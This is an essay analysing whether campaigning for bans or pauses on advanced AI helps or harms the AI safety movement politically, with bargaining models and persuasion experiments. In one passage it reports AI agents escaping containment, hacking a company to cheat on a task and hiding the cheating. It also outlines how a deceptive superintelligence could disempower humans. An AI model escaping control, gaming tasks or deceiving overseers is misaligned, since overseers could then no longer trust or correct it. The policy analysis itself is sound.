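# Political and credibility costs of advocating AI bans for the AI safety movement

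## The demand for a ban and what it could cost

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups and donors who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who work to prevent one. They disagree about what to ask governments for. Some campaign for a ban, which would make it illegal to develop some class of AI, or for a pause, which would temporarily halt the development of more powerful systems. Others ask for modest measures that let development continue under conditions, such as published safety plans, incident reports, audits, testing or licences. Some people who work on modest measures suspect that the campaigners make their job harder, because a politician who has just heard a demand to shut down an industry may stop listening to anyone who sounds similar. The campaigners reply that a blunt demand is honest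 and makes smaller requests look reasonable.

That dispute is about the political effects of demanding a ban, which is a separate question from whether a ban would be good policy. Campaigning for a ban could do damage even if the policy were excellent, and it could be useful for someone to demand a ban even if the policy were bad.

### Why some people want to stop

The fear centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation, or set them to give it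 a chosen goal. AI systems are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A system more capable than people, with goals that nobody quite chose, might disempower humans deliberately, to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If AI takes over AI research, it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months.

Part of this is no longer hypothetical. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. But many well-informed people reject the conclusion. In a 2023 debate that the essay *Pause For Thought* summarises, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that developers' success at making chatbots behave was a sign that work on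 the problem was going fairly well. Others replied that a system can learn to say nice things to the people who control it and still have different goals.

### Four demands

David Manheim, who argued for regulation in that debate, was surprised by how misleading the vocabulary was. Manheim thought many opponents were against something that supporters were not proposing. The same problem confuses arguments about political cost, because asking a senator for a six-month pause is different from asking for a permanent prohibition.

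The best-known request for a fixed-term pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter also asked for much of the moderate programme, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. The six-month term itself had little support. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one person to defend it, and *Pause For Thought* describes the letter as a "watered-down compromise" that people signed to express support for something else.

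FLI's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, says in the same announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the text. The longer a reader expects scientists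 to take to agree on safety, the more the prohibition looks like a ban rather than a safety standard.

A permanent ban includes no conditions for lifting it. Stop AI, a civil-disobedience group, wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level and permanently forbid new ones, arguing that no experiment could prove such a system will stay safe forever. Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, together with a pause on advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a low threshold for superintelligence by including systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

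Unlike all of these, modest measures allow a developer who complies to continue. The distinction is not completely clear, because some moderate plans include a power to stop a dangerous project in an emergency.

### Who asks for what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that used to work mainly on the technical problem, now works mainly on policy and persuasion. Its stated objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). In a footnote, MIRI makes this conditional, saying that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and that it wants humanity to build them once it knows how to do so safely. PauseAI (2024), a protest and lobbying network, asks for a global pause by treaty until developers can guarantee safety and the technology is under democratic control. It adds that the pause should never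 end if the safety problem turns out to be unsolvable.

ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, calls for a prohibition in its *Superintelligent AI* and reports there that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and won the support of over 125 in the UK. But the UK lawmakers signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a prohibition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a favourable assessment, credits about three full-time staff with collecting the signatures in sixteen months, starting from scratch. The signatures show that a group known for wanting a ban can recruit politicians to something milder, but not that those politicians support a ban.

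FLI, too, has supported both a ban and more moderate regulation. Four months after the Statement, it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for what it called commonsense safety rules.

Among the groups that ask only for modest measures, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has one of the more demanding plans. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that federal regulators set minimum safety standards, that government examiners check whether developers meet them, and that the largest developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. Officials could halt a dangerous project at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, co-sponsored California's SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The law, which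 the AI company Anthropic supported, requires large developers to be open about catastrophic risks. Encode's *Our values and priorities* openly describes the compromises involved. Industry lobbied an outside-audit requirement out of the California bill, so Encode lobbied for one in Illinois.

The AI Futures Project, a small research foundation, takes a position between the camps. Its researchers think that nobody can prevent superintelligence but that governments could delay it to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

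Several of these plans set their thresholds by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. PauseAI sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. ARI's oversight would begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, and would apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

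### From the pause letter to the ban bills

- March 2023: FLI publishes the pause letter. Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contains no policy demand.
- May 2024: MIRI announces its "shut it down" objective.
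- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53.
- December 2024: ControlAI begins approaching UK lawmakers.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- October 2025: FLI launches the Statement on Superintelligence. It has since gathered about 134,000 signatures, against some 32,000 for the 2023 letter.
- November 2025: MIRI's researchers publish their draft treaty, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.
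- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, with the audit requirement.
- September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce their bill. Days later ControlAI publishes a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, for the Labour MP Alex Sobel to propose. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) cautions that bills of this type, without government backing, usually have little chance of becoming law.

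### What there is to lose, and to gain

Demanding a ban puts a group's credibility with politicians at risk, meaning their readiness to believe its claims and take its proposals seriously. A senator who considers a group alarmist may also skip its briefing on incident reports. The damage could spread to groups that never asked for a ban, if the senator can't tell the groups apart or if an opponent of regulation deliberately conflates them.

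People who give this advice tend to treat credibility as something that gets used up. MIRI's communications manager recalls being told to "hoard status and credibility points" and not to use any on being weird. MIRI instead believes that credibility comes from saying the same plain thing every time. Its staff accept that politicians may discount them or stop inviting them in the short term, but expect their reputation for candor to survive. Each view could be right about some politicians but not others.

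The campaigners hope to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. If a senator can propose a ban and keep the respect of colleagues, then a ban has entered the window, and mandatory audits are presumably near the middle of it. MIRI's staff would rather "shatter" the window than shift it, because they expect ordinary bargaining to reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise.

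AI researchers matter partly because politicians ask them whom to believe. A researcher who would sign a letter supporting safety testing may not want to be associated with people who would outlaw part of the field's work. A legislator who asks a university for a second opinion may then hear a less favourable view of the whole movement. Calling for a ban could, however, make the movement more candid. According to MIRI, many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. If that is true, someone has to state the view openly before the others will.

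Demanding a ban could make AI more salient to the public, meaning that people would give the issue more weight when they vote or act, whichever side they take. A voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate on the price of petrol. A dramatic demand gets attention that a reporting requirement won't, and that attention may turn mild approval into pressure. The danger is polarization, in which opinion on an issue divides along party lines. If Republicans turned against AI audits because Democrats had taken them up, that would be polarization even if total support stayed the same. Belrose predicted in 2023 that lifting a pause would become a "highly politicized culture war issue". So far the coalition crosses party lines, and the Statement's signatories include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. But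 Sanders is a democratic socialist and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so a bill with their names on it could start to divide opinion by party.

### Compared with what?

Every claim about whether demanding a ban hurts or helps the movement depends on what would have happened to modest measures if nobody had demanded one, which nobody can observe. People easily lose sight of this counterfactual because the reactions they can observe are so vivid. When a minister scoffs or a well-known researcher posts something scathing, it feels as though the demand has harmed the movement.

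A moderate bill may not lose any votes when legislators publicly attack a ban campaign. Suppose 55 members of a 100-member legislature would vote for an incident-reporting bill, and 40 members denounce a ban campaign on television. If all 40 already planned to vote no, the bill has lost nothing. But if nobody denounces the campaign and six of the 55 quietly decide that AI has become too politically risky, the bill fails with 49 votes. The damage depends on how many supporters switch, and they may not say so publicly. Some vocal critics may even have moved toward supporting regulation. For example, a member who calls a ban absurd and offers mandatory testing as the sensible alternative is hostile to the campaign but has also given the moderates what they wanted.

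Friendly reactions are equally weak evidence. The UK lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement were asking their government to keep its promise of binding regulation, and some of them would surely have supported that without a campaign.

A vote count isn't enough either, because a bill can be weakened and still pass. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The 2023 pause letter may have led to deeper cuts by making legislators warier of anything to do with AI safety, or it may have made the bill possible in the first place by making it look moderate. The amendments are consistent with both explanations. An experiment can distinguish between such explanations by showing a ban demand to a random half of its participants, but those participants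 are not legislators and have nothing at stake.

The AI safety movement can choose not to demand a ban, but it can't stop others from demanding one. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the Sanders and Casar bill, comes from an environmental group with its own members and its own reasons to distrust the AI industry. Groups like that might call for a halt whatever safety advocates said, in which case restraint would help the moderates less than they hope. However, the petition opens with AI scientists' estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, an argument that safety advocates spent years spreading.

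## The argument within the AI safety movement

Most of this argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where people who worry about AI catastrophe talk mainly to one another. It intensified in the autumn of 2023, six months after the pause letter, and has continued since.

Critics of ban advocacy worry that an unrealistic demand damages the credibility of the people who make it and of colleagues who never did. They also argue that if the catastrophe is slow to arrive, people will dismiss the next warning more easily, and that modest requests achieve more than they seem to because small wins accumulate. Campaigners dispute each of these arguments.

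### Does an unrealistic demand use up credibility?

Critics of ban advocacy attribute some of their colleagues' optimism to the metaphor of the Overton window, because a push that opens a window wider is easier to picture than one that closes it. But a radical demand can make its supporters, and anyone who resembles them, look unreasonable. Policymakers have little time for each issue, so they judge proposals quickly, by whether the people behind them seem credible and whether experts agree. A radical proposal therefore needs a much better explanation than a modest one.

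Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, recommends learning from people who block housing in Britain. They rarely say they oppose houses, but ask for homes that are affordable, that current residents like and that spare the local wildlife. If no developer can manage all of that, nothing gets built. Clare would ask AI companies for independent audits, ethics reviews and public risk reports, and would not let them release a powerful new model that they couldn't prove safe. One commenter replied that this is pretty much a pause if nobody can yet prove such a model safe. That seems right. The approach would give campaigners much of what they want, but a senator who noticed that it amounted to a pause might feel tricked, which would also damage the movement's credibility.

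Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published a much angrier reply to the moderates that same month. Many people had told them that stopping AI progress would be ideal but infeasible, and that they themselves would therefore ask for something feasible and avoid sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour call this both lying and bad strategy. If everyone who wants a halt keeps quiet about it, politicians conclude that almost nobody wants one, and the few who ask for it look like cranks. On this account, the moderates' silence makes asking for a halt damaging to a person's credibility, and the damage would shrink with each respected person who joined in. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that something related happens in individual conversations. Listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as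 obvious than when the speaker seems ashamed to bring it up.

Neither Leahy nor Alfour has softened his position. Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026 and now directs ControlAI's work in the US, has discussed on the podcast Modern CTO why an outright ban might be the safest path. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour recalls experts warning ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or superintelligence. By the time he wrote the essay, the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. Alfour concludes that persuading lawmakers is easy compared with getting their attention. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The critic searched for five of them at random and found one who had spoken about superintelligence.

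If the experts said that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction, they were wrong, but many opponents of ban advocacy never said that. They admire the 2023 extinction statement and were glad when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning people. They object to demanding a drastic policy, which they consider different from describing a drastic danger. ControlAI's statement did not ask lawmakers to support a ban.

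### Has the window already moved?

A demand that was unrealistic in 2023 may be realistic now. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley said that a pause was all but impossible and that extinction was too weird for a mass movement. By June 2026, Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had called extinction risk from AI the most urgent national priority. The White House had also used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Elmore counts as a partial pause. Elmore thinks people fail to notice such shifts because they remember always having been slightly ahead of their time, as many did after coming to support gay marriage.

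According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs agree on safety standards.

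This evidence weakens the premise that a politician will automatically think less of anyone who mentions stopping, and people who still rely on the arguments of 2023 should at least recheck them. It doesn't show that campaigners shifted the Overton window. AI systems became far more capable over the same three years, which would have alarmed people without any campaign, and Pachocki was asking for voluntary slowdowns, not a legal prohibition.

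### Do politicians tell the factions apart?

Eevee's *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024) drew several complaints about guilt by association. Marcus Abramovitch wrote that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" make AI safety advocates in general look less serious, and that its protesters call the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When others asked for evidence, Abramovitch shared a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Anthropic's chief executive was reckless, and admitted to perhaps misremembering the rest. Another commenter thought this was pretty tame for a protest. The exchange supports the critics' case better than the video does, because if someone inside the movement remembers a chant as worse than it was, a busy congressional aide probably will too.

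In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments enforcing a global ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One critic of ban advocacy has since regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters", sometimes to make a milder idea sound reasonable and sometimes to argue that nobody should listen to the "doomers" at all.

An advocate on the other side asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand that their proposal needed a committee's approval and then got upset about the delay. This is encouraging, but the sample included only policymakers who agreed to talk to an AI safety advocate, and few people criticize a visitor directly.

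Confusion between factions can also hurt the campaigners. In 2023 some AI companies and safety researchers began promoting responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to adopt particular safeguards before its models pass certain levels of ability. Leahy and Alfour complain that safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they admitted to wanting a halt. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the movement disagreed with them.

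Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, the most developed recent case against pause advocacy, expects politicians to distinguish between the factions and benefit politically from doing so. In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building data centres, and within hours moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy". Leicht predicts that condemning a pause will become the easiest way for lawmakers to show that their own AI proposals are not anti-technology. A campaigner could reasonably welcome this, since lawmakers would then be proposing some action on AI. Leicht replies that these moderates will borrow the popular worries about jobs and leave out catastrophe, rather than offer a milder version of the campaigners' programme. Researchers have run experiments on how radical wings affect moderate ones, but Leicht's point is partly about whether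 AI safety has the right kind of moderates to benefit.

### What if the catastrophe is late?

Matrice Jacobine, another commenter in the 2024 discussion, thought that alarmist slogans would carry "extreme reputation costs" if the current type of AI caused no catastrophe, which Jacobine considered likely. Truly dangerous AI might then arrive decades later, when nobody would listen. Greg Colbourn replied that he would accept any reputation costs if everyone survived, and that campaigning might be the only reason they did.

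Colbourn's first answer is a bit too generous, because much of the reputation at stake belongs to other people. The second is harder to dismiss, because a warning that worked and a false alarm look the same afterwards, so success itself could damage the movement's credibility. Jacobine's argument also relied on surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. The argument gets weaker the sooner such systems arrive, and it was certainly stronger in 2024 than it is now that a senior figure at OpenAI doubts that labs can safely continue at full speed.

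*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the possibility of a dramatic change in political will as AI starts to transform the world. If that happens, governments will need a workable plan for stopping that someone has already prepared. Some moderates accept this but still don't want to demand a pause today, because they expect that having described the risks in advance will give them enough credibility when the time comes.

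### Do small wins accumulate?

The incremental strategy assumes that each modest law is difficult to undo and makes the next one easier to pass. Its supporters often cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. They pointed out that a government office now had the authority to collect this information, so a later law would only have to expand the office instead of creating it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the example no longer supports their argument, although a statute would have been harder to undo.

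Campaigners for a ban prefer to talk about California's SB 1047. Its supporters had kept the bill mild, but AI companies fought it anyway and the governor vetoed it. Campaigners argue that if concessions win no goodwill from the industry, advocates may as well ask for what they actually want. But a mild bill is also easier for hesitant legislators to support, whatever the companies think of it. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, and Illinois then added audits. These laws look a lot like steps that build on one another, although so far they remain very far from a halt to AI development.

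Someone with long experience in Washington had a more practical objection. Congress now passes so few bills that the ones that succeed tend to be either transformative or enormous packages. That seems to favour asking for a lot, but the packages favour smaller requests, because small provisions can be added to them.

Leicht's own plan has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protections. They would then develop a market of independent assessors, and finally write narrow rules for whatever problems the assessors found. Campaigners might worry that superintelligence could arrive around the second step, or that moderates will never ask for the later steps. A commenter on the newsletter *AI #35* recalled hearing that the pragmatists secretly supported strong regulation and would say so when the time was right. By late 2023 the commenter thought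 the time was clearly right and had begun to think the promise was oversold.

### Would public pressure make the laboratories safer?

During the 2023 debate, a safety researcher at an AI company argued that a successful campaign could push companies toward safety work that looks good to the public and, in the worst case, lead them to replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Regulators might also be tempted to do what looks good to the public. If the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, lawmakers might burden it with rules. Companies might then switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought much more dangerous. Campaigns also have to fit their demand into about five words, which is too few for the researcher's preferred policy, a pause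 that begins when a model fails specified safety tests.

Another contributor saw the same pressure as leverage. At the time, outside evaluators depended on companies for access to their models, and a company facing an angry public might beg them to test its models. Both predictions assume that companies want to look safe, but they differ on whether outsiders can tell when a company merely looks safe. The researcher's fear is therefore most serious where public campaigning is strong and independent testing is weak, which makes it a better argument for combining any campaign with audits than for having no campaign.

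### What does being a moderate do to your judgment?

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris is concerned more with how well advocates think than with what politicians think of them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that tries to get AI companies to adopt relatively cheap precautions. He calls people who do that sort of work moderates, and people who push for costly restrictions, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI, radicals.

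Moderates spend their time trying to persuade company staff, who know the subject and notice bluffing. They make specific requests, find out whether anyone acts on them, and can express uncertainty. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win first. Shlegeris thinks this makes a big difference, and that radicals often become sloppy and repeat their side's slogans. He says explicitly that none of this shows the moderates' strategy is right. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on them.

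Yudkowsky replied that moderates had got the big questions badly wrong. In 2020 a report from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, had put the most likely date for human-level AI around 2050, and another well-known report had estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Yudkowsky thinks these numbers caught on because they sounded reasonable. Other commenters corrected some of the details and pointed out that moderate methods don't require moderate beliefs, and that two bad forecasts can't settle how a moderate approach affects people.

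Other objections were stronger. It is hard to think badly of people you like and talk to constantly, which is one way industries capture their regulators. The feedback moderates get also reflects how company staff see the world, and it is best on small questions. An engineer can tell you whether a monitoring scheme would work on the company's systems, but is badly placed to tell you whether the company should be building those systems. One commenter compared relying on this feedback to searching for your keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

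Shlegeris is probably right about the details, but the critics are probably right about the main question. Both sides also face political risks. A campaigner who gets a technical fact wrong in front of a senator's adviser may not get another meeting, and a moderate who has spent years befriending AI company staff may struggle to convince the senator that they are independent.

### A simple formula

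Much of the disagreement comes down to four numbers:

net effect = (change in the chance of a ban × its value) + (change in the chance of modest measures × their value)

Suppose a ban has a value of 10 and a modest measure has a value of 1. If campaigning for a ban raises its chance by one percentage point, the campaign gains 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If it also lowers the chance of the modest measure by ten points, it loses 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 and breaks even. The campaign is therefore worthwhile if the modest measure's chance falls from 60% to 55%, but not if it falls to 45%.

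The ratio of ten depends mainly on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, audits and testing will catch most problems, and a ban adds little. If it is extremely hard, a company can pass every audit and still build something that kills everyone. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate how much the difficulty matters. The last column assumes that campaigning raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point.

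| Difficulty of alignment | A modest measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by | A ban cuts it by | Ratio | Break-even loss on the modest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 2 points | 4 points | 2 | 2 points |
| Hard | 3 points | 30 points | 10 | 10 points |
| Nearly impossible in the time available | 1 point | 80 points | 80 | 80 points |

In the bottom row, a bill with a 60% chance of passing can't lose 80 points, so campaigning is the better choice even if it leaves the bill with no chance. This is why warnings about lost goodwill do so little to persuade people who think alignment is nearly hopeless. Someone who is unsure should average the risk reductions across the rows before dividing. With a 90% chance on the top row, 9% on the middle and 1% on the bottom, a ban cuts the risk by 7.1 points on average and a modest measure by about 2.1, a ratio of about 3.4. Even this optimist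 should therefore accept a loss of up to 3.4 points in the bill's chance of passing.

A ban also has downsides, which these numbers don't include. In the 2024 discussion, Matthew Barnett said he would not delay AI's benefits by five years to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider it to reduce the risk by ten points. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could well expect a ban to do more harm than good.

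The law that passes might also be the wrong one. Leicht expects a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and big technology companies to settle for a moratorium in the US alone, after which development would move abroad. If half of the extra chance of a ban were a chance of a US-only moratorium, and that were worth −4, the average value of a ban would fall from 10 to 3, and the break-even loss would fall from ten points to three.

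The formula can also include the ratchet. If a modest measure raises the later chance of a ban by five percentage points, it is worth 1 + (0.05 × 10) = 1.5 instead of 1, and the break-even loss falls to about 6.7 percentage points. If the bargaining arguments are right and campaigning makes modest measures more likely, both terms are positive and there is no trade-off.

The weakest number is the campaign's effect on the chance of a ban, though it looks the least questionable. Nobody knows whether a campaign raises that chance by one percentage point or a tenth of a point. In the original example, using the smaller figure reduces the break-even loss from ten points to one.

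### Honesty

Most of these claims are about cause and effect. Evidence could show whether politicians confuse the factions, whether a failed alarm makes people ignore the next one, or whether demanding a ban makes a modest bill lose votes. Leahy and Alfour's main charge is moral. They hold that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and that you should be honest even if you think honesty raises the chance of doom. They also predict that honesty will work better, but their moral claim doesn't depend on that prediction, so no poll could refute it.

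Commenters disputed the definition. Leaving something out can mislead people, but most people wouldn't call it a lie. Nor is it dishonest to work for your second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, so long as they don't pretend $15 is what they want. Another commenter suspected that many people accused of hiding their belief in a halt didn't believe in one. A norm of public confession could easily lead people to treat every disagreement as a cover-up. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* objects to a similar sorting by Max Tegmark, FLI's president, who divides the movement into people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race at all. A moderate who would love a halt but doesn't expect one fits neither group very well.

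Still, omissions can do harm. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness said that jobs were surely not Altman's worst fear, Altman spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction. One commenter thought such behaviour is why some critics regard talk of extinction as a marketing trick.

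Honesty doesn't oblige anyone to become a campaigner, however. A person can say publicly that they would welcome a halt and still work mainly on incident reporting. Holden Karnofsky, a moderate who had no settled view on which policies to advocate, wrote *We're not ready* (2023) partly out of concern that silence might look like opposition to a pause. The same standard applies to campaigners, so someone who would be content with audits but demands a ban only to make audits look moderate is also misleading politicians.

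## Asking for a ban to get less: bargaining theory and experiments

Some defenders of ban advocacy expect it to work like haggling, where a seller who hopes for £50 starts by asking for £100. They think a legislator who has just refused to outlaw superintelligence will find mandatory testing reasonable. Economists have a standard model of what a legislature will accept, and psychologists have run experiments for fifty years on whether people agree to more after hearing an extreme request. Neither the model nor the experiments support the tactic very strongly, mainly because the people demanding a ban are usually not the ones seeking testing rules.

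### What can pass in a single vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked how much spending an official such as a school superintendent could get local voters to approve. The superintendent proposes a budget, which the voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, they get whatever budget the law prescribes. They will therefore approve more spending than they want, provided they prefer it to the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter.

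AI laws can fit the same model. Put strictness on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), with current law at 1. The deciding legislator, whose vote makes the majority, would ideally like a 4. Current law is three points too lax for her, so she will accept anything up to three points too strict, which is 7. In general:

strictest bill that can pass = (2 × the deciding legislator's ideal) − current law

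A committee chair who wants the strictest possible law should propose a strictness of 7, because a ban, at 10, would fail and leave the law at 1.

Demanding a ban (a 10) beforehand doesn't change any of this, because the legislator compares only the bill in front of her with current law. A ban campaign can help or hurt only by changing one of the numbers in the model or by influencing her in some way the model leaves out.

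The campaign could most obviously change her ideal, and each point of change moves the ceiling by two. If the campaign convinces her that AI is more dangerous than she thought and she moves to 5, the ceiling rises to 9. If it annoys her or makes her take the subject less seriously, and she moves to 3, the ceiling falls to 5. The positions of the bills below are invented.

| Deciding legislator's ideal | Ceiling | Incident reporting (3) | Mandatory testing (6) | Licensing (8) | Ban (10) |
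|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, after a backlash | 5 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 4, with no campaign | 7 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 5, after persuasion | 9 | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The reporting bill passes in every row and would fail only if the legislator's ideal fell below 2, so a backlash poses the least danger to advocates who want only reporting. Advocates of testing or licensing could lose much more from a backlash, but they could also gain more if the campaign persuades the legislator.

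A legislator may not know what policy she wants because she doesn't know how dangerous AI is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) shows that if her dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from her ideal, only her average estimate of that ideal matters. Suppose she thinks 2 and 6 are equally likely to be right, which averages 4. Evidence that raises the probability of 6 to three in four moves the average to 5 and the ceiling on what she will accept to 9. A warning about extinction could have that effect without a demand for a ban, which supports the critics who welcome frightening warnings but object to drastic demands.

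The other number is current law. Romer and Rosenthal prove that the worse this fallback is for the legislator, the more the agenda setter can get. If a reporting law moves current law from 1 to 3, the ceiling for the next bill falls from 7 to 5, because the legislator now has less to gain from further change. Once the law reaches 4, nothing stricter can pass. The incrementalist strategy of using small laws to build toward stricter ones therefore works only if the first law also changes what legislators want, for instance by producing incident reports that alarm them.

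### Unknown ceilings and second tries

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no vote trading, and an agenda setter who knows exactly what voters want, whereas real advocates have to guess. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who is unsure which proposals the other side would veto, and finds that the side with the veto often gets its first choice.

Uncertainty about the ceiling gives even a committed regulator a reason to propose a weaker bill. Suppose a chair thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be 5 or 7. A bill at 7 would pass half the time and otherwise leave the law at 1, for an average of 4, while a bill at 5 would always pass. The chair should propose 7 only if it has at least a two-in-three chance of passing.

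A failed bill can come back in a milder form. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) models a proposer who can make another proposal after each refusal, though both sides lose something by waiting. The chance to try again means the proposer loses less if an ambitious first bill fails, but a legislator who expects a milder bill next year has a reason to reject this year's. The delay matters more for AI than for school budgets if AI systems are improving quickly.

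The ceiling may disappear when there are repeated votes on several issues at once. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who bases each proposal on the result of the last vote. The setter ends up with her favourite outcome whatever the starting law, even though the voters think ahead. This is encouraging for a committee chair who wants strict AI rules, but much less so for PauseAI or MIRI, which don't decide what gets a vote.

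### Large requests followed by small ones

The model also leaves out how people react to each other in person. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues approached 72 students at Arizona State University and asked some of them to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for two years. After these students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of boys from the centre to the zoo for two hours. They agreed about three times as often as students who heard only the zoo request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique.

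The result has survived better than many famous findings in social psychology. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), put the same requests to people on a campus in Cologne. They approached 410 people and got almost the same pattern, as Genschow recounts in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*

Most experiments find a much smaller effect. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) combines 89 comparisons of whether people said yes and 53 of whether they then did what they had agreed to. The technique's correlation with saying yes was .14, and its correlation with following through was .08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If about half of people comply overall, a correlation of .14 means that roughly 57% comply with the technique and 43% without it, while .08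 means 54% and 46%. The lower figure matters for lobbyists because a senator who praises audits in a meeting still has to vote for them. The technique also worked better on students than on other people, so it may work less well on senators.

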